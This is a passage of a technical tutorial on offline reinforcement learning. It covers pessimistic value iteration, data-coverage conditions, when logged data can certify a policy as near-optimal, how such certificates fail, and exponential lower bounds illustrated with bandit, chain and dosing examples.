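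Earlier theory often required all-policy coverage. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes this requirement as hard to satisfy because, in Go, almost every combination of position and move can be reached by some policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) treats the choice between the two kinds of coverage as one of the main assumptions that separate results in the field.

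### Subtracting a penalty at every step

Jin and colleagues extend pessimism to Markov decision processes with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It starts after the last step, where no reward remains to collect, so V̂_{H+1} = 0. Then, for h = H, H − 1, …, 1, it does the following:

1. For each state s and action a, it adds the average recorded reward to the average of V̂ₕ₊₁ over the recorded next states.
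2. It subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a) that is large where records are few.
3. It raises the result to 0 if it is negative and lowers it to H − h + 1 if it is higher, since the remaining reward must lie between those limits. This gives the score Q̂ₕ(s, a).
4. In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest score, and that score becomes V̂ₕ(s).

For a small problem, the penalty can be the margin from BPI-UCRL, (H − h + 1)·√(β/n), where n is now the number of records. A pair with no records gets the full penalty H − h + 1, which brings its score down to 0.

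Penalties also lower the scores of earlier actions. Suppose doctors often give a drug that sometimes leads to a condition the records hardly cover. The drug may have thousands of records and a small penalty of its own, but its score still falls because the poorly covered condition has a low V̂ at the next step. Steier notes that the policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

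For this algorithm, Jin and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

V⋆ − V(π̂) ≤ 2·E[ Γ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ_H(s_H, a_H) ], with the best policy choosing the actions.

The proof assumes that each penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate it corrects. Subtracting it then turns every score into an underestimate, so the learned policy earns at least V̂₁, the value that the algorithm computes for the starting state. It remains to show that V̂₁ is not far below V⋆. Each score is at most 2Γₕ(s, a) too low, with one Γₕ for the penalty and one for the estimation error. The algorithm also takes the highest score in each state, so V̂ₕ(s) is at least the score of the best policy's action there. Writing V⋆ₕ(s) for the most reward that any policy can expect from state s at step h onwards, this gives

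V⋆ₕ(s) − V̂ₕ(s) ≤ 2Γₕ(s, a) + E[ V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) − V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) ],

where a is the best policy's action in s, and s′ is the state that follows. Applying the inequality at step 1, then at step 2 and so on adds up the penalties along the best policy's path and nowhere else.

States that the best policy rarely visits add little to this sum. If it reaches a state in one episode out of a hundred and the penalty there is 1, that state adds 0.02 to the bound. Small penalties on a long path can add up to more. A penalty of 0.01 at each of 20 steps gives a bound of 0.4, which would be too loose to be useful for a survival probability.

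C⋆ turns this into a rate. Suppose the log has K episodes and the best policy reaches a certain state-action pair with probability d at step h. The log then contains about K·d/C⋆ records of it, so its penalty is at most about H·√(β·C⋆/(K·d)). Multiplying by d gives its contribution, H·√(β·C⋆·d/K). The best policy needs only one action per state, so at most S pairs contribute at each step, and the square roots of their probabilities sum to at most √S. Over H steps the shortfall is at most about

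2H²·√(β·S·C⋆/K).

As in the bandit, untried actions affect the bound only through logarithms. When there are too many states to count, Jin and colleagues describe each state-action pair by d numerical features and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in them. The penalty is then small for a pair whose features resemble those in the log, even if the log doesn't contain the pair itself. If the log covers the best policy's path well enough, the shortfall again shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

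The path includes the states that the policy passes through before it settles. These states matter even in tasks that never end, where a policy's value is its long-run average reward and the early steps have no effect on that average. For such tasks, *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) proves that even unlimited records of the states where the best policy spends its time are not enough to learn a good policy, because the learner also has to know how to reach those states. Adding a bounded number of records from the states along the way removes the problem.

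### Identical logs from different environments

The ten-arm bandit also shows why a learner that uses pessimism to find a good arm can't prove that the arm is good. A second bandit is the same as this first one except that arm 2 has mean 0.9, so arm 1's mean is 0.3 below the best.

Both bandits produce logs with the same distribution, because all 10,000 pulls are of arm 1 and arm 1 is the same in both. A learner that has only the log therefore returns arm 1 with the same probability p in each. To succeed 95 percent of the time in both bandits, it needs p ≥ 0.95 in the first and, because arm 1 is a wrong answer in the second, p ≤ 0.05 there. No p satisfies both conditions, and for every p the learner fails at least half the time in one of the bandits.

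The learner could instead abstain when it can't support a claim. But a certificate of 0.05 for arm 1 would be false in the second bandit, so a valid method may issue one there at most 5 percent of the time. The logs have the same distribution in both bandits, so the same limit applies in the first, where the certificate would be true.

The actual shortfall is zero, but from the log we can certify that it is at most 0.417, because the upper bound U stays at 1 while some arms are untried and the lower bound on arm 1 is 0.583.

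If the learner may pull the other arms, about 440 pulls of each are enough for a certificate. The certificate has to allow for arm 1's average being too low and the other arms' averages being too high. Arm 1's average may be 0.017 too low, which puts its lower bound at 0.565, so every other arm's upper bound must come down to 0.615. If the margin is b, an arm with mean 0.45 may have an average as high as 0.45 + b, and so an upper bound as high as 0.45 + 2b. Setting this upper bound equal to 0.615 gives b = 0.083, which takes 439 pulls per arm, or 3,951 for all nine. Only 90 pulls of each arm would be enough if every average happened to equal its mean, but the learner can't rely on that.

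A cleverer method could reduce these numbers, but only to a point. Compare the first bandit with one in which arm 2 has mean just above 0.65, so that arm 1 is no longer acceptable. A standard inequality for bandits says that a learner with failure rate δ can distinguish the two only if

E[pulls of arm 2] · KL ≥ ln( 1/(2.4δ) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one pull gives on average. For rewards of 0 or 1 with means 0.45 and 0.65 it is 0.083, so arm 2 needs at least 26 pulls on average. The logged pulls of arm 1 don't appear in the inequality because they have the same distribution in both bandits. The same argument applies to each of the other untried arms, so every verifiable learner that returns a single arm needs at least about 230 extra pulls in total. Pessimism needs none.

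Wagenmaker and Pacchiano published this separation in general form. Their Example 5.1 has A arms. Arm 1 has mean 1, every other arm has mean 1 − 3ε, and the log contains many pulls of arm 1 but none of the others. Pessimism returns an ε-optimal policy from the log alone. By their Proposition 3, however, any verifiable learner must collect on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² further samples from each of the other arms. The proof uses the fact that an ε-optimal policy must choose arm 1 most of the time, since every other arm's mean is 3ε lower. Finding such a policy therefore identifies the best arm, so known lower bounds for that task apply.

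### What the environment class has to allow

Proposition 3 fails as stated, because Wagenmaker and Pacchiano assume in their general set-up that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. An arm with mean 1 then gives exactly 1 on every pull, and no other arm can beat it. The learner only has to confirm that arm 1's mean is above 1 − ε. If it were lower, the chance of seeing n rewards of 1 in a row would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 59 for ε = 0.05. So 59 logged pulls of arm 1 that all give 1 would certify it without any pulls of the other arms.

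The result depends on the noise model, which the proof doesn't specify. It holds if rewards have normally distributed noise with variance 1 and the means have no ceiling. Arm 2's mean could then be just above 1 + ε rather than 1 − 3ε, and the inequality above requires at least ln(1/(2.4δ))/(8ε²) pulls to rule this out, or 106 for ε = δ = 0.05. In another lower-bound proof in the same paper, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano use normal rewards for convenience and remark that rewards of 0 or 1 would only change the constants. That replacement doesn't work for Example 5.1, because an arm that pays 0 or 1 and has mean 1 has no noise. Lowering all the means solves this problem. The ten-arm bandit has the same gap of 3ε = 0.15 as the published example, but leaves room for another arm to be better than arm 1.

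The separation therefore requires that, for each untried arm, the class of environments contain one in which that arm beats arm 1 by more than ε while everything in the log stays the same. Rewards must also be noisy enough that a few pulls of each arm don't reveal which is best. If each arm's reward never varied, one pull of each would be enough.

A user who knows more about the environment can sometimes avoid the problem. If no arm can have a mean above 0.62, then U is 0.62 instead of 1, and the log of arm 1 gives a certificate of 0.037. If the arms are instead ten doses in increasing order, and neighbouring doses differ in mean by at most 0.005, then arm 1 is at most 0.045 below any other arm, and the learner could certify this even with an empty log. But the log of arm 1 can't confirm either assumption, so the certificate of 0.037 depends on the assumed maximum of 0.62 as much as on the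 10,000 records.

### Is pessimism the right rule?

Since the log can't show whether the untried arms are better or worse, it is fair to ask why a learner should assume the worst about them. Xiao and colleagues compare pessimism with two alternatives for bandits. The greedy rule returns the arm with the highest average, and the optimistic rule returns the arm with the highest upper bound. All three belong to a family that scores each arm by

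r̂(a) + α/√N(a),

with α negative for pessimism, zero for the greedy rule and positive for optimism.

They prove that every rule in the family, within a sensible range of α, has nearly the smallest possible worst-case loss for given numbers of pulls. This is because the worst case depends on the arm with the fewest pulls, and if that arm may be either very good or very bad, no way of scoring it helps in both cases. In the ten-arm bandit, for example, optimism would choose an untried arm and lose 0.15. If the untried arms instead had mean 0.75, the log would look the same, but optimism would be right and pessimism would lose 0.15.

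A finer standard would compare each rule, environment by environment, with the best that any reasonable rule could do there. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can stay within a constant factor of this standard in every environment, and conclude that the field has no well-defined criterion for choosing between offline algorithms. The result matters less in practice than it may seem to, because the proof concerns ratios between losses that may be tiny. With 100 pulls of each of two arms, its construction uses means of 0 and 1, and a rule that picks the arm with the higher average picks the wrong arm in fewer than one in a trillion logs. A rule that favours the better arm from the start is wrong far less often still, so the ratio between their losses is enormous, but the difference is too small for any user to notice.

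Pessimism does better than optimism when the two are judged by how often each outperforms the other. Suppose some arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the rest have been pulled once each. With ten arms, Xiao and colleagues' bound for pessimism is lower than their bound for optimism at least 90 percent of the time if one arm is well recorded, and at least 99.6 percent of the time if five are. These percentages compare upper bounds on the losses, not the losses themselves, but the paper's simulations show the same trend. In bandits with 100 arms, pessimism did best when the behaviour policy mostly pulled the best or tenth-best arm, and optimism did best when it rarely pulled the good arms.

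People whose choices are logged, such as doctors and shopkeepers, tend to repeat what seems to work, so their logs should cover good options better than bad ones, which favours pessimism. Pessimism is a poor choice when a good option is rare or missing in the log for reasons unrelated to its value, for example because a drug was too new or too expensive when the records were made.

If the behaviour policy was very good, a learner may do better by copying it than by using pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a rule that ignores the rewards and returns the most frequently pulled arm. If the best arm makes up two-thirds of a log of 100 records, this rule's expected shortfall is below 0.003, while the general bound for pessimism with ten arms and δ = 0.05 is about 0.6. But the rule can fail completely if the best arm makes up less than half of the log, and the learner usually doesn't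 know whether it does. They also prove that no single setting of the penalty makes pessimism optimal in both situations. This problem does not arise for one-step decisions with at least two states, where pessimism comes close to the best possible rate for every value of C⋆.

The main defence of pessimism is that it makes the best use of whatever the log covers. Jin and colleagues assume only that the recorded rewards and next states come from the environment of interest, so the behaviour policy may have chosen its actions in any way. For problems with linear structure, they prove a lower bound that matches pessimism's error up to factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon, and they call the learned policy the "best effort" that the data allow.

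This doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues, because the two papers judge a rule by different standards. Jin and colleagues expect a small loss only when the log covers the best policy well. Xiao and colleagues also study a similar standard for bandits, which compares a rule's loss with the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when that arm is already known. By this standard, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the losses of the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily many times larger.

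This seems the more useful standard for someone who can't add to their log. When an important action is missing from the log, no method can achieve a small loss in every environment. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano suggest that unverifiable learning may be the more appropriate goal when the data can't support a proof. Best effort justifies choosing the pessimistic policy, but it doesn't show that the policy is near-optimal. In the bandit where arm 2 has mean 0.9, returning arm 1 is still the best effort that the log allows, but it loses 0.3 in expected reward on every pull.

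## Testing whether logged data can prove a policy near-optimal

In the ten-arm bandit, the certificate stayed at 0.417 because the log had no records of nine of the arms, so their upper bounds never fell. A log with enough records of every alternative that might be better would lower those bounds, and an offline learner could then prove that its policy is near-optimal without further interaction.

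The most direct route is to estimate the value of every policy accurately. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, call this uniform convergence. Let V̂(π) be the estimate for policy π, and suppose that every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth. If π̂ is the policy with the highest estimate and π⋆ is the best policy, then V̂(π̂) ≥ V̂(π⋆), and so

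V⋆ − V(π̂) ≤ [ V⋆ − V̂(π⋆) ] + [ V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) ] ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

This is more than a proof needs, and it can take far more data. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2021) studies methods that estimate the transition probabilities from the log and compute values from them. Let p be the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any state-action pair in the log, averaged over the steps. To evaluate all policies to within ε, these methods need at least on the order of H²·S/(p·ε²) episodes. About H²/(p·ε²), up to logarithms, is enough to evaluate the policies that look nearly best, and therefore to find an ε-optimal one. With the 713 patient states of ICU-Sepsis, the two rates differ by a factor of 713, and the extra data would serve to evaluate policies that nobody would choose.

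### Features and the covariance matrix

The model that Jin and colleagues use when there are too many states to count is called a linear Markov decision process. In it, d known numbers, the feature vector φ(s, a), describe each state-action pair, and rewards and transitions are linear in them:

E[rₕ | s, a] = φ(s, a)·θₕ and Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·ψₕ(s′).

The learner knows φ but not θₕ or ψₕ. A problem with few states also fits the model, with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = S·A.

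Averaging the features that a policy π meets at step h gives its average feature vector, φₕ(π) = E[φ(sₕ, aₕ)]. With one feature per pair, this is the list of probabilities with which π visits each pair. Multiplying it by θₕ gives the expected reward at step h, so the policy's value is

V(π) = φ₁(π)·θ₁ + … + φ_H(π)·θ_H.

The covariance matrix describes what the log contains. It adds up the products of the features over all records at step h,

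Λₕ = Σ φ(s, a)·φ(s, a)ᵀ,

and it is large in the directions that the records cover well. The two combine into one number, φₕ(π)ᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φₕ(π), which measures how uncertain the log leaves the learner about π at step h. In a bandit with one feature per arm, Λ has the arms' record counts on its diagonal, and the number for arm a is 1/N(a). Its inverse can therefore serve as an effective number of records for any policy.

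A policy can have many effective records even if the log has no records of it. Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 5 and 10 mg, the mean outcome is a straight-line function of the dose, and the log has 1,000 records each of 0 and 10 mg. With features (1, dose/10)/√2, the untried 5 mg dose has 2,000 effective records, twice as many as either recorded dose. This is because its mean is the average of the other two, and averaging two independent estimates with equal variance halves the variance.

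### A sufficient condition for proof

Theorem 3 of Wagenmaker and Pacchiano states when a log is broad enough. It considers a set Π of policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on a linear score of the features. They show that this set contains an ε-optimal policy for every linear Markov decision process. The main condition, numbered 5.1 in their paper, is that for every policy π in Π and every step h

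φₕ(π)ᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φₕ(π) ≤ max( V⋆ − V(π), ε )² / β.

A further condition concerns the smallest eigenvalue of Λₕ, which measures how well the log covers its worst-covered direction:

λ_min(Λₕ) ≥ β·d²/H².

Here β is d·H⁵ times logarithmic terms, plus a constant times ln(1/δ). If both conditions hold, some algorithm returns a policy with a valid (ε, δ) guarantee using only the logged data.

The left side of condition 5.1 is the squared uncertainty about a policy, and the right side is the squared error the proof allows for it. The allowed error is about ε for a near-optimal policy, because the learner has to show that no such policy beats its choice by more than ε. When a policy's gap, V⋆ − V(π), is larger, the allowed error is about as large as the gap. If ε is 0.05, the error for a policy that is 0.4 worse than the best may be eight times as large as for a near-optimal policy. Errors shrink with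 the square root of the amount of data, so ruling out the worse policy takes only a sixty-fourth as many effective records.

In a bandit the condition becomes, up to constants,

N(a) ≥ β / max( gap of a, ε )²,

and Hoeffding's bound shows why this is enough. Take β = 2·ln(2A/δ). Each arm's margin b(a) is then at most half of max(gap, ε). The learner returns the arm with the highest lower bound. Suppose that all the margins hold:

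- If an arm's gap is above ε, its upper bound is at most 2·b(a) above its mean, and so no higher than the best arm's mean μ⋆. The returned arm's lower bound is at least the best arm's lower bound, which is at least μ⋆ − ε. The difference is at most ε.
- If an arm's gap is ε or less, its own lower bound is no higher than the returned arm's. Its upper bound is therefore at most 2·b(a) ≤ ε above the returned arm's lower bound.

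No arm can then beat the returned one by more than ε, and the learner can see this from the bounds.

Take three arms with means 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, so that the gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.4. For δ = 0.05, 2·ln(2A/δ) is 9.6, which rounds up to β = 10. With ε = 0.05, the three kinds of coverage require these numbers of records:

| Coverage | Gap 0 | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-policy: the best arm only | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
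| Condition 5.1: every arm, according to its gap | 4,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 5,063 |
| Uniform all-policy: every arm equally | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |

Pessimism finds the best arm with the records in the first row, but those records can't be used to prove anything about the other two arms. With the 1,063 extra records in the second row, we can prove that the chosen arm is near-optimal. Whenever the margins hold, the upper bounds are at most 0.698 for the second arm and 0.69 for the third, and the best arm's lower bound is at least 0.651, so the certificate is at most 0.698 − 0.651 = 0.047.

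Condition 5.1 requires fewer records than uniform coverage only when some policies are clearly bad. If the other two arms were within 0.05 of the best, it would also require 12,000 records.

The values of β for longer problems are too large to use. In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, with one feature for each of the 2,500 state-action pairs and H = 20, d·H⁵ is 8 billion. Even without the logarithms, a near-optimal policy would need 3.2 trillion effective records at every step for ε = 0.05, but the study had only 19,275 patients. The theorem shows how the amount of data required should vary between policies, but an analyst has to compute bounds from the log itself to get a usable number.

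### Where every policy can have coverage

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the move from all-policy to single-policy coverage. That move made learning possible from much narrower logs, but those logs often lack the records needed to prove a policy near-optimal.

In some environments, no log of realistic size could supply them. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different final state. With A actions and H steps, there are A^H paths, each a separate policy. However the records are spread, at least one path gets at most 1/A^H of them. If the state in the sepsis problem were the patient's full treatment history, there would be about 10²⁸ paths. Condition 5.1 helps little, because even a very bad path needs some records to show that it is bad.

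Linear structure can remove this obstacle. Jiang and Xie note that in a linear Markov decision process, some data distribution always covers every policy to within a factor of A·d, regardless of the number of states. With A = 25 actions and d = 50 features, the factor is 1,250. But that distribution mixes carefully chosen policies and then picks actions at random. Hospital records are unlikely to look like this, since doctors avoid treatments they expect to fail.

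### How far the condition is necessary

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that condition 5.1 is necessary in the worst case. For any log size and any ε, they construct a class of environments and a log of that size for which every algorithm needs further episodes unless the condition holds with β replaced by a constant times d·H (Theorem 1). Another lower bound shows that the factor ln(1/δ) is also necessary when the learner must find exactly the best policy. The sufficient and necessary versions of the condition differ by a factor of about H⁴, which is 160,000 for 20 steps.

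The theorem is a worst-case result, so a log that fails its condition may still prove a policy near-optimal if the environment belongs to a class with more structure than the theorem assumes. An example is the arm that gave a reward of 1 on every pull when no reward could exceed 1.

They believe that the eigenvalue condition is an artefact of their analysis, and the bandit example supports this. With three arms and β = 10, the condition would require 90 records of every arm, although 63 are enough for one of them by Hoeffding's bound. In a longer problem, it would require records in every feature direction, even one that matters only in states that no policy reaches often. The proof uses the condition to control the error in estimating which states each policy reaches, because the learner has to estimate φₕ(π) from the same log.

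### A procedure that can abstain

Nobody can check condition 5.1 directly, because the gaps depend on the true values and the average features depend on the true transitions. The learner doesn't need to check it, though. It can compute confidence bounds and see whether they are narrow enough:

1. Before looking at the outcomes, fix the features, the candidate policies, ε and δ, and write down what the class of environments assumes.
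2. Compute a lower bound L(π) and an upper bound U(π) for every candidate, wide enough that all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Select the policy π̂ with the highest lower bound.
4. Take the highest upper bound among the other candidates and subtract L(π̂). This is the certificate, or 0 if the result is negative.
5. If the certificate is at most ε, claim that π̂ is within ε of the best candidate. Otherwise abstain, and report the certificate and the policy whose upper bound caused it.

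The claim extends to all policies only if the candidates include a best one, or if U bounds V⋆ itself.

If the worst arm in the three-arm example had only five records, its margin would be 0.69. If all the averages equalled the true means, that arm's upper bound would be 0.99 and the certificate would be 0.32. The learner would have to abstain because of an arm that is 0.4 worse than the one it chose. The report would at least show which arm needs more records.

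Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's algorithm works in rounds and halves its error tolerance each time. In each round it checks whether the log covers all the remaining policies well enough for the current tolerance, and returns nothing if it doesn't. It then removes every policy whose estimated value is more than twice the tolerance below the highest estimate. Bad policies are removed early, so the log doesn't have to cover them well enough for the stricter later rounds. The algorithm therefore benefits from the gaps without needing them as input. Its constants are less favourable than Hoeffding's. If β were 10 throughout and the estimates were exact, the worst of the three arms would need 640 records instead of 63, and the other two would need 10,240 each.

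This algorithm also has to check a list of policies that grows exponentially with d and H, so it is impractical for all but the smallest problems. When there are few states, running the backward calculation of pessimistic value iteration twice, once subtracting the penalties and once adding them, takes less computation and gives a certificate like that of Dann and colleagues. For larger problems, Jiang and Xie describe a method that starts with a chosen set of value functions and discards those that clearly contradict the log. The lowest value that the remaining functions give a policy is a lower bound on its true value, and the highest is an upper bound, provided the set contains the policy's true value function.

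Bounding each policy's value separately can give looser results than necessary when the two policies are nearly the same. If they differ only in one rare state, estimation errors in the other states affect both values equally and cancel when the learner bounds the difference V(π) − V(π̂) directly. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's lower bounds for particular environments also start from such differences.

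If the assumptions hold, the procedure remains valid even when the log is narrow. It abstains more often, but its chance of making a false claim doesn't rise above δ. Bastani and colleagues define sample complexity as the number of records at which a valid algorithm also answers with probability at least 1 − δ. In these terms, condition 5.1 ensures that the learner will be able to answer.

The failure rate δ applies to all logs, including those on which the learner abstains. A procedure with δ = 0.05 could abstain on 95 percent of logs, make a false claim on the other 5 percent, and still meet the definition. Someone who sees only the published claims can't assume that 95 percent of them are true.

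### How a certificate can be false

The bounds may hold for each policy separately but not for all of them together. Yin and colleagues point out that most results on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from data that another policy produced, concern a policy fixed in advance, so they don't apply to one the learner chose using the same data. Suppose 1,000 arms each give a reward of 0 or 1 with mean 0.5, and the log has 100 pulls of each. The 95 percent margin for a single arm is 0.136. An arm that gives a reward of 1 at least 64 times will therefore have a lower bound above its true mean, which happens to a given arm in about one log in 300. With 1,000 arms, the chance that this happens to at least one is about 96 percent. The learner then chooses such an arm because it picks the highest lower bound. The margin that covers all 1,000 arms together is 0.230. The correction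 has to count every policy the analyst considered, including those tried and dropped.

Wrong features can produce a false certificate even when the statistics are correct. In the drug example, suppose the mean outcome is 0.5 at 0 and 10 mg but 0.8 at 5 mg. The straight-line model predicts 0.5 for all three doses. With 1,000 records of each recorded dose, the learner could certify 0 mg as within about 0.09 of the best dose, although it is 0.3 worse. More records would only shrink the certified gap towards zero. Steier warns that applying linear guarantees to arbitrary neural-network features can give this kind of misleading confidence.

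Steier recommends fitting value functions and then computing their Bellman residuals on held-out records. The residual is how much the estimated value of a state and action differs from the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. If the residuals grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate. The test is worth running, but it can only find errors where there are records. In the drug example it would find none, because a straight line always fits two doses exactly.

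Even where there are records, the residuals are hard to interpret. Jiang and Xie explain that the average squared residual mixes the model's error with the randomness of the next state. Separating the two directly requires two independent next states from the same state and action, which a simulator can produce but a log usually can't. Offline, one can fit another function to estimate the random part and subtract it, but that function must also be accurate. Adding features can create a different problem. Many methods require that applying one step of the backward calculation to any value function the features can express gives another function they can express. With more features, more functions must meet this requirement, so a larger set can violate it even if a smaller one didn't. The requirement always holds in a linear Markov decision process, but it may not hold if only the value function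 is linear.

A hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome, can make a certificate false even when every action has plenty of records. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that the recorded link between action and reward then differs from the effect of taking the action. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, but the records don't show which. Treatment A saves 90 percent of the mild cases and 50 percent of the severe ones, while treatment B saves 95 percent and 60 percent. B is better for both groups and would save 77.5 percent of all patients, compared with 70 percent for A. But doctors give A to 90 percent of the mild cases and B to 90 percent of the severe ones. In the log, 86 percent of the patients who received A survive, compared with 63.5 percent of those who received B.

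Each treatment makes up half of the log, so coverage is excellent. With a million records, the procedure would certify A as the best treatment, with a certificate of zero, even though A loses 7.5 more patients per hundred than B. Theorem 3 doesn't apply to this log because it assumes that recorded outcomes have the same distribution as those produced by taking the recorded action in the recorded state.

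A valid certificate is still possible without this assumption, but it is much larger. Half of the patients received A, and 86 percent of them survived, so giving A to everyone would save at least 43 percent of all patients, even if A would have killed everyone who received B. Giving B to everyone would save at most 81.75 percent, even if B would have saved everyone who received A. The certificate for A is the difference between these bounds, about 0.39, and more records would not reduce it. An analyst who can justify a limit on how strongly the hidden factor affects treatment and survival can get a certificate between 0 and 0.39, but that limit has to come from medical knowledge or from a trial that assigns treatments at random.

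## Problems in which no good policy can be found from logged data

In the ten-arm bandit, a pessimistic learner found the best arm, although no one could prove from the log that it was the best. In some problems, an offline learner can't even find a good policy, while a learner that interacts with the environment finds one quickly.

### A chain of twenty right choices

Suppose a chain has 20 states, with four actions in each. The right action leads to the next state, and the other three end the attempt. The only reward is 1, for taking the right action in the last state. The learner doesn't know which actions are right.

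In a chain of 20 steps with one right action out of four at each step, uniformly random actions complete the chain about once in 4²⁰ episodes, or 1.1 trillion. Only a quarter of the attempts that reach a step get past it, so the longest run in a log of a million episodes typically covers about ten steps. An offline learner can learn roughly the first ten right actions from this log, but it has to guess the other ten, with about a one in a million chance of getting them all right.

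An interactive learner that sees its current state can repeat the actions that worked and try a new action in the state where it last failed. Each failure rules out one action in one state. If each of 20 states has three wrong actions, the learner fails at most 60 times.

The random log has poor coverage. C⋆, which compares the best policy's visits with the log's records, is about 73 billion here. The learner could learn the whole path from a single recorded success.

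Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general bound from chains like this one. They suppose that someone has to fix the behaviour policy before seeing the environment, for example because others must approve it first. Whatever policy that person picks, there are environments with S states, A actions and horizon H in which every offline method needs at least on the order of

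A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

episodes to return an ε-optimal policy with probability 1 − δ.

In the proof, the right action in each state is the one the behaviour policy picks least often. The final reward is noisy, with variance 1 and a mean of 2ε or −2ε, so the learner has to decide whether the end of the chain is worth reaching. Episodes that stop before the end contain no information about which mean is correct, even if the learner already knows the right actions. With 20 steps, four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the proof shows that a learner needs at least 22 trillion logged episodes. An interactive learner needs at most 60 failures to find the end and 68 visits to distinguish a mean of 0.2 from −0.2.

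A good behaviour policy doesn't necessarily help, because the log may still lack the states a better policy would visit. Xiao and colleagues show that the number of samples needed remains exponential even if the behaviour policy's value is within 2ε of the best. If the end of the chain is worth only 2ε, a policy that never gets there already meets this condition.

The paper also argues that A^min(S, H) random episodes are enough, apart from polynomial factors. The proof of this half of the result wrongly treats acting at random as equivalent to picking one fixed rule at random and following it. The two differ when a state recurs, because a fixed rule repeats its action there. Suppose a state has two actions, a right one that moves on once in 100 tries and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, and a wrong one that ends the episode. Given enough time, a randomly picked fixed rule gets past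 this state half the time, but random actions get past it once in 101 episodes. With 20 such states in a row, random actions reach the end in about one in 10⁴⁰ episodes, compared with about one in a million for randomly picked fixed rules. The lower bound still holds because its proof doesn't use this step.

### Knowing the form of the value function

The chain has only 80 state-action pairs. Most practical problems have far too many to record them all, so the learner has to generalise from the recorded pairs to the rest. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following policy π, and Q⋆ is the same quantity under the best policy. The learner searches a class of candidate functions, such as all linear functions of d known features.

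Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the true function. The true function is Q⋆ when the goal is to find a good policy, and Q^π when the goal is to evaluate a policy π. All-policy realizability means that the class contains Q^π for every π. This is still a weaker assumption than a linear Markov decision process, in which the rewards and transitions are linear too.

In supervised learning, realizability means that the class contains a perfect classifier, and with enough data the learner will find a good one. A program that learns to recognise cats can count its mistakes on labelled pictures, and Hoeffding's bound shows that the resulting error rate is close to the true one. Jiang and Xie stress that realizability is often insufficient in reinforcement learning. Each record gives a reward and a next state but not the value of Q⋆, so the learner has to add its own estimate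 of the value from the next state on. Building one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping.

### A log that shows where to look

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) proves that bootstrapping can cause an offline learner to fail even with ideal logged data. The result concerns tasks without a fixed last step, in which a reward t steps away counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

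The assumptions favour the learner. Q⋆ is linear in known features. An adviser who knows every environment in the class, but not which one is real, chooses the policies that produce the log. For each recorded state and action, the learner is given the exact average reward and next-state probabilities, as if from infinitely many records.

Exact records still may not determine Q⋆. Suppose that a state and action have features φ, and that the best action in the next state has features φ′. If Q⋆ = φ·θ with θ unknown, the record gives the equation

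φ·θ = r + γ·φ′·θ, or (φ − γφ′)·θ = r.

The record therefore constrains θ only in the direction φ − γφ′. For example, if γ = 0.99, the reward is 0, and a single feature is 0.99 now and 1 in the next state, the equation becomes 0 = 0, which is true for every θ. More records of the same point add no information. This problem disappears with a fixed horizon, because the value at the last step is the reward and the learner can work backwards from there. Zanette notes that d·H well-chosen exact records are then enough.

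In the hard problem for finding a policy, an action is a point a in the unit ball in d dimensions, with no negative coordinates. The environment has a hidden direction w of length 1. Action a leads to a second state, which offers the same actions, with probability a·w/γ (or 1 if that is smaller), and otherwise the task ends. There are two versions of each environment:

- In one, these actions never earn anything.
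- In the other, action a earns a·w − γ whenever that is positive, which happens only in a small cap around w. Choosing w at every step earns a total of 1.

The first state also offers a safe action worth 1/2. If the log contains no action from the cap, every reward in it except the safe action's is 0, and both versions produce the same log. The learner can take the safe action or choose w, and each choice loses 1/2 in one of the versions. The recorded transition probabilities may even reveal w exactly, so the learner knows which action needs testing, but the log doesn't include that action.

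Whoever plans the log doesn't know w, so the log would have to cover every possible cap. Let 1/𝒩 be the share of the ball's surface in the cap around w and the opposite cap together. Zanette proves that finding a near-optimal policy requires at least 𝒩/2ᵈ recorded actions, which is 76 billion for d = 20 and γ = 0.99. A related construction gives a bound of 𝒩, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, for evaluating a given policy. That bound applies even if the estimate only has to be within 1 of the true value, on a scale from −1 to 1, more than half the time.

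An online learner needs to try 21 policies. It first tries the unit vector along each of the 20 axes, scaled by γ, and each time the probability of reaching the second state equals one coordinate of w. It then tries w and receives a reward of either 0.01 or 0. If it had to estimate the probabilities from ordinary samples, about 1,000 tries along each axis would nearly always be enough to locate the cap. The learner does well because it can choose its last action after seeing the results of the earlier ones.

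### Good coverage that still fails

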